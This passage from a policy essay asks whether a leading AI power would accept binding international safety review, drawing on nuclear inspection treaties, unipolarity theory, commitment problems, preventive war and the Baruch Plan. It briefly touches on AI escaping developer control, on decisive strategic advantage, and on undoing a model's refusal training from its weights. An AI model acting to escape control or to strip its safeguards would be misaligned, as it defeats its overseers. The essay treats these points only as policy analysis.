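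Both sides could explain the calm that followed the Cold War. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argued that Western alliances had outlived the Soviet threat because institutions bound their members and the United States restrained itself. Schweller thought the allies had no reason to fear the United States, which shared their goals and had little history of conquest. He argued that the durable institutions resulted from peace among the democracies. He also would not have expected a bound state to enlarge NATO and send troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, as the United States did in the 1990s.

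The best reply came from another political scientist, Robert Jervis. He conceded that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules, but argued that they affect the decision earlier, by changing what leaders want and what tools they have when they make it. In his example, Britain, Germany and the United States neglected chemical weapons between the world wars, partly because their armed forces disliked them. This made the weapons less attractive to leaders in the Second World War than they would have been after years of investment. The institutions in this case were national militaries, but Jervis thought international institutions could have similar effects. He thought NATO was a large part of the reason Germany has no nuclear weapons.

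An AI review body might matter in this way too. If developers expected a certain kind of model to fail review, they might stop building it, and a government that later wanted to ignore the reviewers would have no such model ready to release. But Jervis was describing habits and loyalties that form over decades, and the American lead in AI is a matter of months. He also found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry, because he thought the power and relative isolation of the United States let it resist much of this influence.

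Schweller answered that Jervis's argument was very hard to disprove, because its defenders could always say that states would have broken more rules without the institution. He proposed testing it by looking at how often states break the rules as the leading state declines. If institutions slowly reshape their members, violations should become less frequent over time, even during the decline. If violations become more frequent, the leading state's power was the main reason states had complied.

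The history of the World Trade Organization gives Schweller some support, though it is only one institution. The United States complied with many of its rulings when it was most dominant, but disabled the appeals system two decades later, when China had become a serious competitor. Habit and a large community of trade lawyers did not prevent this.

### Two treaties that let the inspectors in

The theory has stronger support in cases where great powers have opened their weapons sites to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union first did this on a large scale under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones, according to the State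 Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

Inspectors first checked each side's declaration of what it had and where, at 133 Soviet and 31 American facilities. They also watched the missiles being destroyed, and the treaty allowed each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah.

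New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at sites with deployed weapons, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Arms Control Association says inspectors could choose a missile at random and confirm how many warheads it carried.

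| | INF Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 2011–2026 |
| Short-notice or on-site quota for each side | 20 a year, later 15, then 10 | 18 a year |
| Inspections carried out | 851 by the United States, 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors | 328 by both sides together |
| End of inspections | May 2001, as the treaty provided | Spring 2020 |
| End of the treaty | The United States withdrew | The treaty expired |

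The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* is the source of the New START total, and it also reports 21,727 notifications about the movement and status of weapons. The INF totals differ even though the quotas were equal, probably because the Soviet Union had more sites to check and more missiles to destroy.

Reciprocity made the inspections easier to accept, because each government could tell its generals that they were getting as much access as they gave. Rose Gottemoeller, the American official in charge of arms control, told reporters in 2012 that the Americans would declare an inspection about a day after the Russians declared one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

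The United States also had a lot to gain. It had long demanded on-site inspection, and Gorbachev gave way, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. American negotiators pressed especially hard for the permanent post at the Votkinsk missile plant. The plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much like it from outside, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The Soviet inspectors at Magna were watching a plant that used to make the American Pershing II. Washington probably learned more from the inspections than Moscow did, although the terms were formally equal.

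Inspection can help the inspected state. Under an earlier treaty's counting rules, the United States appeared to have more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START replaced those rules with a count of the warheads on each missile. An accurate check could similarly help a developer whose model is safer than its rivals suspect.

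### How both arrangements ended

The INF inspections stopped on schedule in 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and formally withdrew in 2019. By the time of the dispute, the treaty no longer gave either side the right to send inspectors. Inspections might not have settled the dispute, since they had covered declared sites and a new missile could have been elsewhere.

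Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. The United States and Russia agreed to halt visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that it did not have equal access to American sites. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty and blamed American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The State Department (2025) still could not certify that Russia was complying at the end of 2024.

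In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington wanted a new agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons and addressing China's growing arsenal.

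China refused to negotiate at that stage. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts first. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed only to hold talks on nuclear risks and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Russia, rather than the stronger United States, stopped the New START inspections. A country may block a review because it is losing a war or falling behind and wants to hide it. American consent to AI inspections would therefore not be enough, because a trailing country might still refuse inspectors.

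### Consent of a dominant power, or of equals

The two treaties are weaker evidence about how a dominant power would behave than one might infer from their inspection totals. The United States and the Soviet Union were rough equals when they accepted inspectors. In 1987 each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and neither could expect to win an arms race outright.

The United States became far stronger than Russia after 1991, yet it continued the INF inspections for another decade and signed New START in 2010. It also let Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine take part in inspections on American soil after they inherited Soviet treaty rights. So a country can be dominant overall and still open its weapons sites to a weaker one. But the United States and Russia remained close to equal in long-range nuclear weapons, which New START covered. The INF missiles were gone by 1991, so continued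 inspections put few American secrets at risk. China fits the same pattern from the weaker side, since it refuses to join while its arsenal is so much smaller.

Neither treaty was a binding multilateral review. The two parties inspected each other, and no outside agency could issue orders based on the findings. A party that found a violation could complain in a joint commission, threaten to build more missiles, or leave the treaty. The threat was credible because both sides had large arsenals. A country that trails in AI may have nothing comparable to threaten the leader with.

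### An illustrative acceptance condition

Simple arithmetic with hypothetical numbers shows how dominance changes the decision. Suppose that dominance is worth 1 to the leader, and that losing the race or suffering a shared catastrophe is worth 0.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The leader's chance of winning the race without review |
| c₀ | The risk of a shared catastrophe without review |
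| c₁ | The risk of a shared catastrophe with review |
| s | The value the leader keeps under an agreement, if there is no catastrophe |
| k | The cost of inspection to the leader, such as delay and leaked secrets |

Without review, the leader has to avoid a catastrophe and also win, so it expects (1 − c₀)p. With review, it expects (1 − c₁)s − k. Review pays when the second amount is larger than the first, which is the case when

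c₀ > 1 − [(1 − c₁)s − k] / p

Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning and would keep 0.6 of the winner's payoff under an agreement. Suppose also that review would cut the risk of catastrophe to 2 percent without reducing the leader's payoff further. The leader then expects 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588 with review. Without review, it expects 0.7 times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is less than 0.588 when that chance is below 0.84. The leader therefore does better with review if it puts the risk of catastrophe without it above 16 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, keeping the risk with review (c₁) at 2 percent.

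| Case | p | s | k | Review pays once c₀ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2% |
| A leader, free inspection | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 16% |
| A leader, costly inspection | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 23% |
| A near-certain winner | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0 | 38% |

Two equal rivals who would split the value evenly benefit from any reduction in risk, provided inspection has no drawbacks. Washington and Moscow were close to this position in 1987. A near-certain winner gives up much more by agreeing, and would do so only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above one in three. Ikenberry, who assumed that the leader's advantage would fade, expects a large gap in power to make restraint easier. Here the gap makes restraint harder, because the leader is comparing a shared outcome now with outright victory.

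The illustration leaves out a lot. The leader might consider a catastrophe much worse than losing to a rival. If a catastrophe is worth −1 instead of 0, the 16 percent threshold falls to about 8 percent. If instead there is a 10 percent chance that the rival cheats and leaves the leader with nothing, the threshold rises from 16 to about 24 percent, so verification matters even to a leader that wants a deal.

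Nobody can observe c₀ either, so the leader has to estimate it, and a government or company that has invested heavily in its own models may underestimate it. The formula also treats the leader as one actor, but a president, a legislature and several companies may disagree about every number in it.

The leader may also have better options than the two in the formula. It could test its own models at home and keep control of the results. It could also press for a treaty that binds its rivals but exempts the leader, which would give it much of the safety while requiring it to give up little. A leader will usually prefer an exemption if it can get one, so other states would have to make clear that they would refuse it.

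### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that rivals may find a deal easier to reach while they are still unsure which of them will come out ahead. They suggest that the United States and China could promise in advance that whichever of them first built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think each country would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything.

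The two options give the same share on average, so the argument depends on the first part of the share being worth more than the last. If, again as an illustration, value rises with the square root of the share, a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45 and the gamble is worth 0.2. This assumption is reasonable for a country that wants security and prosperity. It fails for a government that cares mainly about being ahead of its rival, because such a government would consider half of everything a poor substitute for winning.

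MacAskill and Moorhouse add that superintelligence could create so much wealth that even a leader should want to share. They compare a guaranteed 80 percent of a very large pie with an 80 percent chance of the whole pie and a 20 percent chance of nothing. Their argument is about dividing power and wealth, which asks more of a leader than a safety review does. It still applies in part, because a country that doesn't know whose model will be the first to fail a test has some reason to want the test to be fair.

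MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share power. The chance of a deal may start to shrink earlier, as one side's odds of winning improve. But unequal odds don't rule out a deal by themselves, because the leader could ask for a larger share. A country with a 95 percent chance of winning might settle for 95 percent of the value. The loser's bigger worry is that the winner will take the remaining 5 percent as well, since nobody will be able to stop it. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, where a deal is hard to make because one side will later be strong enough to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that credible promises would be very hard to make, though they hope that AI itself could help.

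A review treaty has one advantage over a promise to share the winnings, because the parties would start carrying it out during the race. Each could see whether the other was holding back models that failed review and, if not, stop cooperating while its own models were still competitive. A side that later won outright could still expel the reviewers.

Disbelief is another obstacle to an early agreement. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse found it remarkable that so few important decision-makers had taken in the possibility of such rapid progress. A government that thinks the danger is remote will put c₀ near zero and see little reason to accept inspectors, however unsure it is of winning. Incidents like the Hugging Face break-in may change its mind, but by the time it has enough evidence to worry, it may also have a much better idea of who will win.

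## What theories of a single dominant power imply for an AI leader

A deal that rivals make while the AI race is still open has to hold after one of them pulls clearly ahead. Political scientists have debated a similar situation, without AI in mind, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States as the only great power. They call such a system *unipolar* and its one great power the *unipole*. They disagree about how long a unipole can keep its position and whether other countries are safer while it does.

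Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, so AI is not unipolar in this sense. The theories are more useful for judging what might happen if the gap grew, and how governments might behave if they merely expected it to grow.

### Whether one power's lead lasts

The balance-of-power scholars Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne expected American dominance to pass. No world government protects states from one another, so each has to worry about any country strong enough to attack it. Good behaviour by that country doesn't remove the worry, because its next government may behave differently. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* quotes Waltz's view that weaker states would fear a dominant power's future conduct even if it showed "moderation, restraint, and forbearance". Such states *balance* against the leader by arming themselves or forming alliances until it has an equal again.

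*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015) reports that Layne made this argument in 1993, while Waltz was still predicting that Japan and Germany would become great powers. Neither did, and the United States still had no equal when Monteiro published his article almost two decades later.

William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for balancing to be worth trying. A state that began to arm against the United States would attract its hostility long before it could match it, so most states would do better to side with it. Wohlforth expected American dominance to last for decades. He also expected it to be peaceful, because no other state could fight the United States for first place, and the United States had the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that kept other major powers from competing with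 each other. He did not predict an end to all wars, and he thought the argument was weaker for small states with no close ties to Washington.

Monteiro (2013) agrees that the lead can last, but he thinks this depends on how the leader behaves. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, a summary of his book, he argues that a rising country with nuclear weapons is already safe from conquest. It will build a military to rival the leader's only if the leader tries to hold back its economy or ignores its security interests. In his view, China had not built such a military because the United States had let it grow.

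Michael Beckley, one of the reviewers in Wohlforth and colleagues, thought this was too optimistic. China wanted things that American restraint would not give it, such as control of Taiwan, and had increased its defence budget by 170 percent in a decade. He added that if nuclear weapons prevent all-out war, they may make a short conventional war look safer.

AI makes Monteiro's condition harder to meet. If governments come to see advanced AI as a main source of economic growth, keeping chips and models from China will look like an attempt to hold back its economy, even if Washington's reasons are military. A review body that withheld approval from Chinese models would look much the same, unless it also delayed American ones.

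None of these scholars discusses AI review, but their forecasts imply different advice for an AI leader. If Waltz and Layne are right, the leader will lose its position and should settle the rules while it is ahead. Ikenberry gives the same reason for restraint. If Wohlforth is right, the leader can take its time, and most other states will probably accept whatever review body it designs. If Monteiro is right, the leader can safely wait only if it doesn't pressure its closest rival in the meantime.

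### Why weaker states arm against the leader

Monteiro disagrees with Wohlforth mainly about peace. He sorts the other states by whether they can deter the leader. *Major powers* can make an all-out attack on them too damaging to the attacker to attempt. He puts every nuclear state except the United States in this group, including China and North Korea. *Minor powers*, which include both Japan and the small Pacific island of Niue, lack this ability.

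In a world with several great powers, a minor power that feels threatened by one of them can ask another for protection. A unipolar world has no other great power to ask. Major powers are a poor substitute, because they are already safe, they benefit from good relations with the leader, and they can't send much force abroad. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Serbia counted on Russia when NATO bombed it in 1999, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

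The minor power also can't be sure what the leader wants. Most states still give way to the leader. The few that resist tend to be states whose regional enemies are the leader's allies, because they gain little from the existing order.

Monteiro calls the position of these states "extreme self-help". They have no protector, so they try to build up their own defences, and the best defence available is a nuclear weapon. The leader could never again coerce a country that had one, so it demands that the minor power stop. The minor power refuses, because giving in would leave it as exposed as before, and the leader may attack before the weapon is ready.

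War can also start when a minor power tries to make a smaller change and misjudges what the leader will tolerate. Monteiro's example is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A war can then speed up other countries' weapons programmes. Two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told American officials that North Korea had nuclear weapons.

This mechanism currently fits AI only partly, because China is a second AI power. A government that distrusts American models or an American-run review body can turn to China for models and diplomatic support. It would lose that option if the American lead became large enough to make Chinese models irrelevant.

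### What the leader's strategy implies for review

In Monteiro's theory, a unipole, or single dominant power, can choose among three strategies. They differ in how it treats the status quo, by which he means borders, countries' alignments, and the distribution of power. The last column of the table is an inference from his theory, because he was writing about war, not AI.

| Strategy | The leader's aim | Conflict Monteiro expects | Inference for AI safety review |
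|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Keep the status quo | Wars between the leader and minor powers that arm or test its limits | The leader supports strict review of others and seeks an exemption for itself |
| Offensive dominance | Change the status quo in its own favour | Wars between the leader and minor powers that reject its demands or arm | The leader refuses any review that could slow it down |
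| Disengagement | Leave other regions alone | Wars among other states, including major powers | The leader stays out and does not help others enforce their rules |

A leader can mix these strategies. According to Monteiro, from 1990 to 2001 the United States defended the status quo in most of the world but largely left Africa alone after withdrawing from Somalia. After the September 2001 attacks, it switched to offensive dominance in the Middle East.

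Defensive dominance would probably produce the most extensive review, at least formally. A leader that wants to preserve the distribution of power has good reason to support inspectors who can stop others from catching up, as the nuclear powers did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states would have equally good reason to suspect that the safety rules were meant to keep them behind.

Monteiro argues that disengagement keeps the leader out of wars only if it is complete, because states that expect the leader to return will keep arming against it. Complete disengagement is hard to imagine in AI for a country whose companies sell their models all over the world.

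Monteiro recommends a version of defensive dominance that he calls "defensive accommodation", in which the leader keeps its military lead but lets other economies grow. He writes that unparalleled power requires "unequalled self-restraint". The closest AI policy would give other countries access to chips and civilian models, and might include limits on the leader's most threatening systems. But he recommends restraint as a way to stay dominant, so a leader following his advice would not come close to accepting a review that could make it lose first place.

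### Thirteen years of war in twenty-two

Monteiro supports his claim about conflict by counting great-power years. Each great power adds one great-power year to the total every year, so five great powers add five.

| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
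| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |

The difference from the Cold War is smaller than it looks, because the Cold War total counts each calendar year twice, once for each great power. If the United States and the Soviet Union were never at war in the same year, at least one of them was at war in 14 of 44 calendar years, or 32 percent. The unipolar figure is almost twice this maximum.

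Wohlforth (2012) praised the article in *Article Review 17* but raised a more serious objection, calling its measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" The dates support him, since the wars over Kuwait and Kosovo account for one year each and the other eleven years of war run without a break from the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Without Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States was at war in 2 of 22 years, or 9 percent, a lower share than in either earlier period.

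Monteiro could reply that the invasion of Iraq is the kind of war his theory predicts, so it makes no sense to remove it. The war in Afghanistan fits his theory less well, because it followed a terrorist attack rather than a minor power's attempt to arm. Wohlforth also pointed out that both wars soon became campaigns against insurgents, and that these campaigns accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. A theory about how states treat each other doesn't obviously explain these campaigns.

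Wohlforth argued that the unipolar period was the most peaceful on record, whether one counts wars, deaths, or a person's chance of dying in organised violence. This is compatible with Monteiro's figures on how often the leader fought, because the world as a whole can become safer while the leader's enemies are in more danger than before.

The main weakness of the evidence is the small sample. Monteiro says the unipolar era is too short to test his theory, and all 22 years of evidence come from one country, so nobody can separate the effects of unipolarity from those of American habits or the shock of September 2001. The United States also never tried global disengagement, so that part of the theory has no evidence behind it.

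Beckley questioned the mechanism as well as the numbers. He noted in 2015 that no country had started a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that the programmes Monteiro discusses began during the Cold War. Countries mainly want nuclear weapons because of local threats, and many with a great-power protector considered building them anyway because they feared being abandoned. Beckley also thought a single dominant power has less reason to attack minor powers, because no rival great power can make use of them.

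He concluded that any strong state has trouble promising not to attack a weaker enemy, however many great powers there are. This weakens Monteiro's theory of unipolarity but makes his mechanism more relevant to AI, since it means the United States and China could have the same problem without either becoming a unipole.

### Where the theory stops

Monteiro's theory assumes that, even with a unipole, other states can still follow their own policies and major powers can still deter an attack. He says that if one state could control the external behaviour of all the others, it would be a hegemon rather than a unipole, and his theory would no longer apply. This might happen, for example, if the leader became able to destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a first strike, which he thought unlikely.

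Some writers on AI worry that one actor could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Research on unipolarity can't show how a state with such a lead would behave, because no dominant power has ever had that much power. Such a state would have no outside reason to accept a safety review it didn't want.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI can give anyone this advantage. The "wonder weapons" and devastating cyberattacks that might produce it are speculative. An attacker would also have to keep retaliation bearable, which is difficult because a few surviving nuclear missiles could destroy several cities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect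 nuclear forces even from superintelligent AI. They are less sure than Fearon, and add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

Governments can act on the fear of a decisive strategic advantage whether or not one is possible. In Monteiro's terms, nuclear weapons make China a major power, so it can safely get along with the leader. AI that could reliably find and destroy those weapons would turn China into a minor power with no protector. If Chinese leaders expected this, they would have a reason to act while their deterrent still worked.

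### Preventive war as a commitment problem

A state fights a *preventive war* because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose the United States were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and sincerely promised to respect China's independence. China would have to rely on that promise after losing any means of enforcing it. Both governments might prefer a kept promise to a war and still end up fighting. This is the commitment problem again, and the political scientist Robert Powell showed that it can lead to war even if each side fully knows the other's strength and aims.

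Patell and Guest put the rival's choice into a simple model. If the rival attacks now, it pays the cost of a war, c. If it waits, it loses nothing if the leader holds back, but it loses a larger amount, V, if the leader uses its advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Their model assumes that the leader will get the advantage. The version below adds some doubt about this, with d as the chance that the leader gets it and a as the chance that it then uses it against the rival. The rival attacks if

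d × a × V > c

Suppose, for illustration, that losing its independence would be five times as bad for the rival as a war. If the rival is certain that the leader will get the advantage, it attacks when it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the leader will misuse it. If the rival thinks the leader has just a 30 percent chance of getting the advantage, it attacks only if it puts the chance of misuse above two-thirds.

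Doubt about the technology therefore makes war somewhat less likely, which is why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reassurance. The leader rarely has to prove that it is harmless, only to keep the rival's fear below the point at which war looks better. But a sudden advance in the leader's models raises d, which can push the rival past that point even if the leader's intentions haven't changed.

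### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A rival could try to stop the leader without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. A state might start with cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. Each side would expect this, so neither would make the bid. The paper called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

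If a threat of sabotage worked, a large lead would be less valuable, because the leader couldn't turn it into dominance. The leader's odds of winning in the earlier acceptance condition would fall, so a lower risk of catastrophe would be enough for it to accept review. A believable threat could therefore make a dominant country behave more like one of two equals.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the threat. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks could disable a large AI programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

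The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could also make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous.

A further problem with threatened sabotage is that both sides have to know what would trigger it. Inspectors can count missiles, but two governments can look at the same AI model and disagree about how dangerous it is. A rival might attack a project that was nowhere near a decisive advantage, or overlook one that was close to it.

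Review could help by giving both sides the same evidence about the leader's models. But the leader might refuse because that evidence would also help a saboteur decide when, and perhaps where, to strike.

### Whether review would reassure a rival

Patell and Guest examine several ways for the United States to show that it would not use a decisive advantage against others. In their model, spending money alone would not show this, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Such a government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable.

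A public promise works better in principle, because breaking it carries a penalty. But the penalty has to be at least as large as everything an aggressive leader could gain from dominance, or the leader will wait until it has the advantage and then break its promise. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other governments may no longer be able to punish the leader.

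The most concrete of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The threat of losing them might still not deter a country that AI had made enormously rich, and Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this at present.

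Binding review would have to do its work before the leader was strong enough to ignore it, by stopping the leader from completing a threatening system or showing the rival that no such system existed. Patell and Guest explain that the rival would need to believe two things:

- The leader's known models cannot help it overrun other countries, or would reliably refuse to.
- The leader has no powerful models that it is keeping secret.

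Reviewing the models that companies submit for release can provide evidence only on the first point. That evidence also goes out of date. Someone with access to a model's weights can easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and an approved model can help build a successor that nobody has checked.

A more basic problem is that safety reviewers check whether a model might escape its developer's control or help criminals, while China fears a model that does exactly what the American government wants. Such a model could pass every safety test and still leave China more frightened, especially if the treaty exempted military models. To reassure China, reviewers would have to examine what the American armed forces could do with AI, and the United States would probably resist that more than any other inspection.

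Leaving AI development to private companies may not help much either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. The Pentagon has since awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million.

Attempts to reassure other governments can also alarm them. Patell and Guest warn that if Washington wrote special rules for AI-derived weapons, other governments might conclude that it would soon have such weapons. A review that found an American model alarmingly capable could have the same effect, even if the United States then withheld the model. Patell and Guest focus on what the United States could do alone and leave multilateral agreements to later research, so their paper can't settle whether a multilateral review would be more convincing.

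### How fear of losing encourages haste

The leader has reason to fear a race too. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence has three dangers: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Loss of control would harm the winner along with everyone else, so even a confident leader has a reason to want outside checks.

But competition weakens that reason. Developers can work faster if they take less care over safety, so the least careful one may finish first, and the others may lower their own standards to keep up. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. A leader thinking this way would reject a review that delayed it by a few months, even if the leader agreed with the reviewers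 about the danger.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing was compatible with safety. He proposed that the United States build a healthy lead, devote part of it to making superintelligence safe, and then use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes both that China would not attack before the United States succeeded and that the American government would still care about a safety regime after winning. The plan also faces the commitment problem, because the United States would offer to share control when it least needed other countries.

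Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They see no public sign of it, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". They also note that neither country has the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

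This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, since a government could hide a racing programme. The American order of June 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, was also the kind of technology control they had found missing. But if they are right about China, an American leader that rushes because it fears losing may create the competitor it fears.

### Accepting review or finishing sooner

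A rival's fear can push the leader either to hurry, which shortens the period in which it is vulnerable to attack, or to reassure the rival, which gives the rival less reason to attack. Suppose the leader needs twelve months to complete a system that its rival would find intolerable, with a 5 percent risk of attack in each month. Its chance of getting through the year without an attack is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. The table compares this case with some alternatives, all with invented numbers.

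| The leader's choice | Months until completion | Monthly risk of attack | Chance of no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 12 | 5% | 54% |
| Hurry without the rival noticing | 8 | 5% | 66% |
| Hurry and alarm the rival | 8 | 7% | 56% |
| Accept a review that reassures the rival | 15 | 1% | 86% |
| Accept a review that barely reassures it | 15 | 4% | 54% |

A review that adds three months has to cut the monthly risk from 5 percent to below about 2.7 percent to do better than hurrying in secret. An ordinary safety review might not manage this, because it doesn't examine what the rival fears most. Hurrying loses most of its advantage if the rival notices, so a leader that expects spies in its laboratories has more reason to accept review than one that trusts its own security.

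The table covers only the risk of attack. Hurrying also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its own system, which is a reason to accept review if the leader takes that danger seriously. On the other hand, the table leaves out any progress by the rival. If the rival is racing too and has not accepted review, the leader may lose first place during those three extra months.

For now, fear seems more likely to make the leader hurry than accept review. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration already cites the risk of losing ground to competitors as an argument against regulating AI. Fear of being attacked for getting too far ahead would favour review, but so far it appears mainly in researchers' work.

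## The Baruch Plan, a nuclear monopolist's offer of international control

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other countries accepted international control of atomic energy. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an authority that would run every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon. Under the plan, no great power could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

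The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to a dominant AI power accepting binding review. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied it in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about later technologies, including AI. They call it a rare moment when influential people in a country with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They also warn that it is a single case, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

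### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The American offer grew out of a belief that the monopoly would not last. In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could have a monopoly on atomic weapons. A month later the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

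James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, needed a policy to take to the new commission, so he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, did most of the drafting. In under eight weeks, the consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

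The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail, because if every country could run its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was really for. They wanted an Atomic Development Authority to run all the dangerous plants, so that any such plant in other hands would be a violation regardless of its stated purpose. The Authority would also own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Countries could still do research and generate power under licence, with fuel treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon doubted that this treatment would work, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the consultants' hope for it was misguided.

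The report also proposed that the Authority spread its plants across several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed, each side would have some of them and nobody would be far behind.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its advantages slowly. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that the first release of information might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The plan required the United States to stop making bombs only at some stage after the Authority opened, and the committee left the date to the American government. The committee included General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and opposed sharing its secrets.

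### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch to present the American plan largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and rewrote parts of it, leaving more of the mining and refining to private companies and adding punishments for violations.

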